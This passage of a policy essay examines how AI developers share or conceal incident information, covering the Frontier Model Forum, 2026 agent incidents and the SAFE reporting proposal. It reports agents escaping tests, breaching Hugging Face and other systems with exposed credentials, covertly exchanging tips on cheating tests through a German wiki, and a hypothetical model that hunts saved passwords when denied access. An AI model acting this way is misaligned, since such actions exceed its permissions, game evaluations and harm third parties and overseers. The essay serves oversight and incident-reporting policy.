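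Having few companies would not ensure that they use the information they share. In 2000, BP had three serious accidents in two weeks at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, and its chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. Five years later, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. US investigators found that BP had not systematically reviewed its refineries to make the changes that the Scottish accidents called for, even though sharing lessons between its own sites would not have helped a competitor.

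## Sharing among the few frontier developers

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement, the closest thing AI developers have to INPO's private website of lessons. The agreement has no inspectors, and no insurer or regulator backs it. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could tell one another.

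### What the agreement covers

Members can exchange three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting autonomously. The Forum had already tested briefings on findings that members were publishing anyway, including jailbreaks Anthropic had discovered.

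In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for this information, including testing models, improving safeguards and checking one's own systems for the same weakness. All nine concern safety or security, so a member may use the information to fix its own model but may not tell a customer about a rival's weakness. The Forum also says its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

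None of the Forum's published examples is a member's own accident. An agent's escape from a test could still qualify, either as a failure of safeguards or as evidence of autonomy, and members may use shared information to improve their plans for responding to incidents. But a member could report the flaw without mentioning that it had caused an incident. That might be a sensible compromise, since the other members would get most of what they need to repair their own systems and the reporting member would avoid much of the embarrassment. The others would not learn how long the fault had gone unnoticed or which warnings the staff had missed, though, and could easily repeat those mistakes.

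In the models of repeated sharing, firms share because they lose something if the others catch them concealing information. The Forum's public documents mention no penalty for concealment. They describe the agreement as voluntary and don't specify anything that members must report, so a member that stayed silent would probably not be breaking any rule. Members could still punish a firm informally by telling it less, but nothing the Forum has published shows that they have done so.

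The results are also hard to judge. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports shared or how many of the six members had contributed, so one firm could have supplied nearly everything. In September 2026, none of the titles on the Forum's *Publications* page was for an account of incidents that members had shared. The Forum could publish a yearly total of reports shared without identifying a member or revealing a flaw.

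Several important developers are outside the agreement, including xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI developers on safety, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. xAI does accept some outside scrutiny. In May 2026 it joined Google and Microsoft in giving US officials early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Companies may find it easier to reveal weaknesses to a government than to rivals.

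The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as future work. Its most recent step is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited comments until 21 December 2026 and quoted executives from five companies, all existing members. The scale rates a jailbreak by combining what it makes possible with how easy it is to find and use. It covers only jailbreaks, but a similar scale for agents that leave their test environments would make it harder for a developer to argue that its case was too minor to mention.

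### Sharing information about outsiders

The best-documented sharing among these companies concerns an outside threat. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). In this copying, known as adversarial distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them, in breach of the developer's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

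These companies have good reasons to share this information even if they don't trust one another. A copier that OpenAI blocks can copy Google's model instead, and the resulting product would take customers from both companies. OpenAI therefore benefits from helping Google recognise the copier, even if Google never shares anything in return. The warning also reveals nothing embarrassing about OpenAI. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, so the benefit of sharing may be large.

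Developers have weaker incentives to share information about their own accidents. Their sharing of information about copying shows that six competitors can build a working channel and use it when their interests coincide, but it is poor evidence that they use the channel to report their own failures. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, because an outsider carries out the attack but it succeeds only if the developer's safeguards fail.

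### The incidents of 2026

The public record contains more information about how developers handle their own failures. The table covers the main cases in which a developer's agents left a test or used other people's systems without permission.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others, and whom | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Hugging Face breach** | From 11 July | 20 July, with early signs in late May | 21 July: Hugging Face and the public | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, then an internal alert on 19 July |
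| **Anthropic: three organisations entered** | Before 23 July | About 24 July | By 30 July: the organisations it could reach, then the public | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| **OpenAI: German wiki** | Over about two months, including June | Weeks before it told the public, according to employees | European Commission, on an unknown date; the public on 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
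| **Google: three companies entered** | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September: the public | Wall Street Journal report |
| **OpenAI: six further cases** | Various | Various | 16 September: the public | New reporting process, promised after the wiki case |

It can be unclear when a developer "knew" about an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. The company connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, nearly two months after its staff first saw the behaviour, and told Hugging Face and the public within a day. BP had a similar problem after Grangemouth, and a pool of competitors can do little about it.

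Hugging Face had made its announcement without knowing whose model was responsible. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In its first account, OpenAI (2026) promised a full technical report. Later in July, it added that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter a few accounts on other services. OpenAI published the full report on 26 August, alongside a report by two outside research groups (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

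OpenAI handled the wiki case very differently. Its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective pieced this together from the site's edit history. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The day after the researchers' report, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the case publicly (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

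In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case similar to behaviour already described in documents about its models, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is true, and any developer can use the lack of a standard as an excuse for not reporting. OpenAI promised its own standard within weeks. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour on 16 September and said it would publish such reports regularly.

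By October OpenAI had also reported that its agents had breached an Australian government website, tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites, and put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He said the company first had to understand enormous activity logs and work with the affected organisations.

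OpenAI's regular reports are a real change because a developer that publishes on a schedule doesn't have to decide each time whether to announce something. But OpenAI still chooses which cases to include. Readers could judge its candour only by checking how many of the cases outsiders discover were already in its reports. The wiki case would have counted against OpenAI by that measure.

Olson's theory suggests that a small group has an advantage because its members notice what the others do. In these cases, a victim, volunteer researchers, reporters, employees and a testing company noticed the incidents. There is no public sign that a rival developer detected any of them. Having few developers may help outsiders more than rivals, because a reporter trying to find out whose agents are running uncontrolled on the internet has only a few companies to contact.

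### Why the disclosures came so close together

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents nine days apart in July, and OpenAI and Google made further disclosures within two weeks of each other in September. The developers could have been reciprocating one another's openness. They could also have feared that someone else would expose them, or found that disclosure was less damaging once a rival had gone first.

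A simple inequality shows why dates alone cannot separate these explanations. Let D be what a developer loses by disclosing an incident, *q* the chance that outsiders would otherwise find out, and X what it would lose if they did. Let R be the value of any extra information that rivals would share in return. The developer discloses if

D < *q*X + R.

Suppose D is 4, X is 10, *q* is 30% and R is zero. The developer stays silent because the expected loss from exposure is 3, which is less than D. If a rival then discloses a similar incident, the developer will follow if any one of three things happens: D falls to 2 because its own news looks less remarkable, *q* rises to 50% because reporters start asking questions, or R rises to 2 because it now expects information in return. An observer would see the same disclosure on the same day in all three cases.

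Anthropic's conduct fits reciprocity fairly well, since it followed OpenAI's disclosure with its own and urged other laboratories to search too. But if Irregular's account is right, Google stayed silent for about seven weeks after two rivals had published. OpenAI also kept the wiki case to itself through August, although it had Anthropic's account by then. If the members were reciprocating, they might have been doing so privately.

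Fear of exposure explains the cases at OpenAI and Google better. Hugging Face was already investigating the breach and had thousands of recorded actions to work from, so OpenAI could hardly expect to stay anonymous. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, and Google confirmed its own, only after others had reported them. Political pressure was growing too. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress were demanding urgent action and that two of them had written to OpenAI asking about similar cases. According to one of the two, OpenAI refused to answer.

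Anthropic's case fits less well because the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so disclosure exposed the company to claims that might otherwise never have arisen. Still, Irregular knew about its own faulty exercises by late July, and Anthropic may have expected the story to come out. A company that searches more than 140,000 test runs also creates a written record of what it finds, which staff may later talk about.

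The third explanation, that one company's disclosure makes it less damaging for a rival to disclose, also fits Anthropic. The three entries into other organisations' systems that it disclosed looked minor beside a rival's earlier disclosure of an attack by hundreds of agents. The explanation fits Google badly, because disclosing in August, after two rivals had done so, should have been less damaging than disclosing in September, when Google also had to explain the delay. Google may have judged the damage differently as part of a listed company whose main business is advertising.

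Part of the cluster may reflect when the incidents happened rather than what developers expected from one another. Several companies' models became capable of this behaviour at about the same time, and some of the companies used the same supplier. Incidents that happen together tend to become known together, even if each developer is no more candid than before.

Incidents that no outsider knows about would be the best test of a developer's motive for sharing. If the developer keeps publishing them after press interest fades, fear of exposure is an unlikely motive. Reciprocity becomes more plausible if it publishes them only while its rivals do. OpenAI's regular reports could supply this evidence over a year or two if they record who else knew of each incident and when.

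### A testing company as go-between

A supplier that works for several developers can pass on a lesson without any of them having to tell a rival. Irregular may have done this in late July, when it says it notified the affected laboratories. Anthropic had found its incidents by 24 July, so Irregular could have learned of the flaw from Anthropic and then told Google, although neither Anthropic nor Irregular has confirmed this. Alternatively, Irregular may have found the flaw itself after reading OpenAI's account.

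Either way, the warning came late. If anyone had recognised Google's incident in May, Irregular could have repaired its exercises two months before Anthropic searched its records. A testing company also has mixed motives. It wants its customers to be safe, but when it is at fault, warning them means admitting that its product failed. Its contracts may also stop it from telling one developer what happened at another.

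Software suppliers are in a similar position. After its agents exploited flaws in a widely used program for distributing software, OpenAI reported the flaws to the company that makes it. Once the supplier repairs the program, every customer benefits, including OpenAI's rivals, and nobody needs to know which incident led to the repair. A developer probably gives up less by sharing this way than through any other form of incident sharing. However, it works only for faults in a shared product, and the other customers don't learn why an agent went looking for the flaw.

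Testing companies do not always learn from each other's incidents. In October 2026, agents in tests run by another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. Epoch published an account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, so once again a victim informed the public. The causes may have differed from those at Irregular, but the general danger of test agents reaching real websites had by then been in the news for three months.

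When there are few developers, a few suppliers can serve most of them. One supplier can then warn nearly the whole industry in a day, but its mistake can also affect several developers at once, as Irregular's did.

### What silence costs a developer

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would bring in independent evaluators, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could considerably raise the chance of detecting concealment. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers who worked beside the operators found what INPO's visiting inspectors had missed.

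The review of the Hugging Face breach suggests that the usefulness of an outside review depends heavily on its terms. OpenAI invited two researchers from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, gave them a few days in its offices and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach. A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that period and was outside their remit. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the developer for continued access and want to stay on good terms with it. A utility could not easily refuse INPO's inspectors because its insurer required membership, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew an evaluator's access without objection from an insurer.

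The White House accord of 29 September adds little pressure to share for now. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press describes it as a way for the firms to police themselves. The accord includes xAI, which is not in the Forum, but leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which are, so neither group includes all the developers that might learn from an incident.

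The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, could do more. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. An investigator who can demand documents makes it riskier to hide an incident, but also riskier to write a frank report, because the report may become evidence. In the inequality above, the investigation raises both *q* and D, so a developer could respond by disclosing more or by writing less down.

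Employees may be the most effective check on concealment. Suppose 30 people at a developer know of a concealed incident and each independently has a 3% chance of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one does is 60%. If only three people know, it is 9%. A developer with large security and research teams therefore has more trouble keeping a secret than a small one, so the risk of a leak depends more on the size of each company than on the number of companies. Pressure from executives could lower each person's chance of talking, and may have done so for several weeks if the employees' account to Reuters is right.

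Customers can put only limited pressure on frontier developers. Agents from three of the leading developers entered other organisations' systems in 2026. A business that left one of the three over safety would have few comparable suppliers, and two of those had the same problem. Public ratings might help buyers compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, grades companies on information sharing and public messaging. Such ratings could encourage disclosure if they reward published reports, but would discourage it if they count incidents against a developer.

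Openness can also earn a developer goodwill from the organisations affected and from other companies. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers defenders its strongest cybersecurity tools, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, less than a week after his company had been trying to find out who had attacked it. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned, so a detailed account probably earned it some goodwill in the industry.

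A stronger system could come from the industry itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers police one another, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that such a body test the most powerful models before release. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It could require members to report incidents and expel those that conceal them, which the Forum's agreement apparently does not do. But Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Without a regulator behind it, the new body would resemble the chemical industry's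 programme more than INPO.

Promises to governments have the same weakness. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to provide early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. In October Singapore's prime minister suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot for sharing information about serious failures and near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. A pilot could at least test whether developers will report near misses to a body that has no power to punish them.

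### What the law leaves to choice

Developers already have a legal duty to report some incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, providers following the accompanying code of practice also report the root cause, send updates every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If Google's incident had counted as serious and Google learned of it in late July, the deadline would have passed by mid-August, five weeks before the public heard about it.

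The public might have heard nothing even if Google had reported on time. The European Commission did not confirm that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki until the press had covered the case, and it would not say when the report had arrived. A confidential report to the Commission does not warn rivals unless the Commission shares what it learned. But it does make sharing easier, because a developer that has already written up the root cause can send a shortened version to the Forum with little extra work.

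US law leaves much more incident sharing voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI. Developers may therefore still be free to decide whether to share information about an agent that breaks into a company without physically hurting anyone.

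The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would not have closed this gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they occur outside structured testing. The breach of Hugging Face and the incidents in Irregular's exercises all began in tests. An exemption for testing sensibly avoids a report each time a model misbehaves in a simulation, but it makes much less sense once the model has reached someone else's computers.

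These laws apply mainly to the few developers that train the most capable models. If those developers disclose more than small ones, part of the difference may come from the laws rather than from how many competitors they have.

A legal duty to notify the government of incidents could also reduce sharing if telling other members about a near miss triggered it, as the Forum has warned. Legislators could avoid this by stating that a report to a sharing pool does not by itself trigger the duty, while keeping the duty for the incident itself.

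### Antitrust and liability

Companies often cite competition law as a reason for caution. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Official guidelines used to describe which collaborations were safe, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral, 2026) reviewed the dispute. Testifying to Congress, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

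The companies disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for coordination on safety, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies could work together without one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026 would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. This exemption might not cover a developer's own accidents, which its rivals most need to hear about.

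The Forum's members shared jailbreaks and warnings about copying for more than a year without an antitrust exemption, which suggests that the law does not prevent well-supervised exchanges. An account of why an agent escaped need not include prices or release dates. The legal risk grows when members discuss what to do next. Customers gain if six developers learn of the same flaw and each repairs it, but if the developers also agree to delay their next models, customers may have fewer choices for a while, even if the delay makes everyone safer.

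Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His complaint is partly about who writes the rules, but it also applies to incident information. If six companies know about a dangerous flaw and their smaller competitors do not, the six will have safer products. The Forum could respond by sharing lessons with outsiders once members have fixed their own systems, or by admitting more companies. Many smaller firms already have their own body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members when it proposed its SAFE guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

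Ownership ties between the Forum's members add to the antitrust concern. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. These ties should make some members less eager to exploit an incident at a company they partly own, but they also mean that the Forum has fewer than six fully independent competitors.

Liability deters developers from sharing the most detailed accounts of incidents. If an agent damages a company's systems, the developer's explanation of the root cause may help that company sue, especially if it shows that staff ignored warning signs. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to government agencies might become public. Without that clarity, a developer may describe an incident without explaining its cause.

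Aviation protects people who report incidents, and legislators could similarly bar courts from using a developer's report to a sharing pool as evidence against it. A victim of the incident could still sue over what happened to its own systems. The protection would have to cover only the report, because a developer could otherwise shield damaging internal records by sending copies to the pool. Even then, a developer whose victims have noticed nothing may prefer to stay silent, because not writing a report is legally safest.

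## Sharing among many releasers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people keep copies, alter them and sell products that use them. The developer therefore cannot repair a fault for everyone at once, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It may not know who these people are, and they may not know about one another. Most of them fall outside the reporting laws for frontier developers, so nearly all their sharing is voluntary.

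### One flaw in 700 models

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model for office work that has a dangerous behavior. When a program denies the model access to a file, the model looks for a saved password and tries again. Other people publish 1,000 derivatives. Some people only compress the model to run on cheaper computers, which leaves the behavior in place. Others train it further on legal or medical documents, which sometimes removes the behavior by accident. 700 of the derivatives still have it.

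An accounting firm installs an agent that uses one of the 700 versions, which a hobbyist trained on tax questions and someone else compressed. The agent finds a client's password and opens the client's payroll system. The firm notices, stops the agent from reading saved passwords and has no further trouble.

| | What it knows | What it gains by telling others | What it risks by telling |
|---|---|---|---|
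| **Accounting firm** | What its agent did | Very little, since it has solved its own problem | A claim from the client, lost business |
| **Client** | Perhaps that someone used its password | Possibly compensation | Little |
| **Whoever compressed the model** | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Goodwill from users | Fewer downloads |
| **Hobbyist** | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Goodwill from users | Fewer downloads |
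| **Original developer** | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Fewer accidents involving its model | Its reputation, and customers for any paid services |

The accounting firm knows the most about the incident but has the least reason to report it. The original developer may never hear of it, although it could make the most use of the information. If the firm, the compressor and the hobbyist each have a 30% chance of passing the report on, it reaches the developer about 3% of the time.

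Having more firms does make it more likely that at least one will report a shared problem to the developer. If 200 firms have the same problem and each has a 2% chance of writing directly to the developer, the chance that at least one does is 98%, compared with 18% for ten firms. The developer of a popular model will therefore probably hear about a common fault. It may still not recognise the fault as its own if the complaint is about, for example, an accounting agent with an unfamiliar name.

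Once the developer understands the fault, it can publish a corrected model, but the 700 derivatives stay as they are until someone rebuilds them. Real families of models are much larger. By Hugging Face's count, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 151,000 derivatives in 2026, so a flaw that only a tenth of them inherited would affect about 15,000 models. A few accounts publish a great many derivatives, so warning them first would quickly cover a good part of the affected models. Some of the other accounts belong to people who published one model and never came back.

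Criminals can also learn what to look for from a public warning. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it before publishing, but the developer in this example has to warn people while vulnerable copies are still in use. That is a legitimate reason to delay, but a less honest developer can use it as an excuse.

Nobody in the chain is clearly responsible for telling the others. The original developer trained the habit into the model, the hobbyist didn't test for it, and the accounting firm left passwords where an agent could read them. Each can reasonably think that another should write the report. If none of them does, no one will notice, because no one expected a report.

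### Reports from outsiders

People who had no part in building or using a model also find flaws, and they have no sales to lose by reporting them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that receive such reports, recording which problems each accepts, what information its form collects, and what happens to a report afterwards. OpenAI runs two of the systems, and Anthropic and Google run one each. Three belong to the security organisations CERT, CISA and MITRE, one is a Mozilla scheme that pays people for finding flaws, and four are public databases. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had security researchers try an early version of a new form using real flaws those researchers had found.

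The existing reporting forms have little in common. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models must fill in a separate form for each company, and may well stop after the first.

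The companies seldom make up for this by passing reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. This finding comes mainly from forms, published policies and interviews, which would not reveal a private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum. It also concerns flaws that outsiders report, and a developer may treat its own accidents differently. But a developer loses less by passing on an outsider's report than by admitting to an accident, so if developers rarely share outsiders' reports, they are unlikely to share much about their own accidents.

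Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse, which may be illegal even to send as evidence. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required. The reporter can then download the report or send it in one step to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

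At present, the developer that receives a report of a flaw decides whether its rivals hear about it. With FLARE-AI, the person who found the flaw decides, before any developer can object. Competition between developers and the number of developers then matter much less, except that with more recipients, more people have to check reports that may not concern them.

The form would help less with the accounting agent because it selects recipients by the name of the affected model. A report that names only the hobbyist's derivative might never reach the original developer. Most existing forms record little more than the model's name, although developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version and how the user reached it. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through further training. Hugging Face, which helped develop the form, can count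 derivatives because it has some record of which model each came from, and the form might be able to use that record to find related models.

There is no evidence yet that the form increases reporting. The trial sessions led to clearer wording and added options such as "unknown", but Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether people file more reports or developers respond faster. They also expect small developers to find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to the form. Outsiders can report only what they can see, which rules out most failures inside a company.

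### Public databases

The four databases in the comparison accept reports about any developer's system and need nobody's permission to publish them.

| | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Incident Database** | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
| **AVID** | Hazards and vulnerabilities | No | No |
| **AIAAIC** | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | No | No |
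| **OECD monitor** | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | No | Yes |

Of the sources here, only these databases cover developers equally well whether or not they cooperate. But much of their material comes from the press, and reporters write about companies their readers have heard of. Suppose six frontier developers have 100 incidents in a year and the press covers half of them, while thousands of other releasers have 1,000 and the press covers 2%. A database built from that coverage would hold 50 incidents from the six and 20 from everyone else, so the six would account for 71% of recorded incidents but only 9% of actual ones.

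A database may also hide a common cause. If agents at an accounting firm, a clinic and a school all misuse saved passwords, the press will probably name the three organizations. The database will then have three unrelated entries, unless someone works out that the agents were all built on the same open-weight model. The press rarely covers near misses, and outside accounts seldom include the root cause because the evidence is in the logs of whoever ran the agent.

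### What SAFE would require

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is intended to gain access to those logs. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched a week earlier, put SAFE forward for comment on 4 August 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and reusable tests that anyone could adopt.

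Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would have to report. An incident counts if an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses, and would have to keep prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. Cybersecurity Dive adds the 72-hour deadline in this timetable:

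| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

A member would have to report an incident even if it had believed the agent was in a simulation, as Anthropic did during its tests. Anthropic found its three incidents by Friday 24 July. If the deadline runs from discovery, a confidential report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the day Anthropic told the public. If Irregular's account is right, Google would have had to tell SAFE in early August and, unless one of the exceptions applied, the public around the end of that month, more than two weeks before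 it did.

Wei and Heim list a reporting system's goal and who submits reports to it among the first things its designers have to decide. SAFE's range of submitters is unusually broad. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, companies that deploy AI, large customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and firms that provide testing, hosting, cloud services or tools. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control. Reviews would also consider whether a supplier had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on, as Irregular's faulty exercises did.

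This mixture makes SAFE different from a pool of rivals. A hosting company sees the traffic that an agent sends, and a customer sees the damage, so either could report an incident that the developer would prefer to hide or doesn't know about. In the password example, SAFE could receive reports from an accounting firm and a clinic, compare their logs and find the model they had in common, which neither could do alone.

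The draft is weaker on incentives to report. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with the software around an AI agent acting as the flight recorder. NASA can offer some legal protection to pilots who report, but Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies. The records that members would have to keep are the ones a lawyer for the accounting firm's client would most want to read. The threat of a lawsuit might therefore persuade some firms to stay outside SAFE and log less, so that they have no such records to hand over.

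The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement, and mentions no penalty for members that don't report incidents. Heavy penalties, though, might keep companies from joining at all. Large customers could put some pressure on companies by buying only from those that promise in their contracts to report incidents to SAFE, much as the nuclear industry's insurer required plant owners to belong to INPO. No similar requirement would work on a hobbyist who gives a model away.

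### Backing a proposal and filing a report

Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* makes clear that a working group within a larger alliance is drafting the SAFE guidelines, and that a company can belong to the alliance without promising to report anything. Press accounts often describe SAFE as a plan by more than 120 organisations, but that is the size of the whole alliance. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is some evidence of goodwill, but nobody had yet had to submit an embarrassing report.

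The alliance has grown since August without much visible progress on SAFE. On 2 September it moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts software projects that competing companies build together and is a more neutral host for SAFE than a chipmaker that supplies most of the industry. The software company GitLab joined in October, but GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) covers open code, tools and documentation, and does not mention SAFE or incident reports. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents SAFE as a draft open for comment. There seems to be no public sign that the alliance has adopted final rules or that a member has filed a report. A first report would be confidential, so outsiders might not know about it, but there was no channel for sending one at the draft stage.

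The alliance's membership also has gaps among both large and small developers. The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation* reports that Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, are members but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The partners listed in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* include SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. The alliance therefore includes at least one frontier developer that the Forum does not, but lacks the two that published the most detailed accounts of their incidents. Its list of 120 established organisations contains very few of the thousands of people who publish derivatives.

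Whether members report near misses would be a good early test of SAFE. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. Near misses also carry the least legal risk, since nobody has suffered a loss, so members who won't report them are unlikely to report anything worse.

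### Government proposals and common categories

Security experts want something like SAFE to exist. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research ranked possible projects. They placed dedicated systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked an open library of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, and it would not require any company to disclose its own security problems. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular and helped design the study. They disclose that several recommendations could bring the firm business, but incident sharing is not among their examples.

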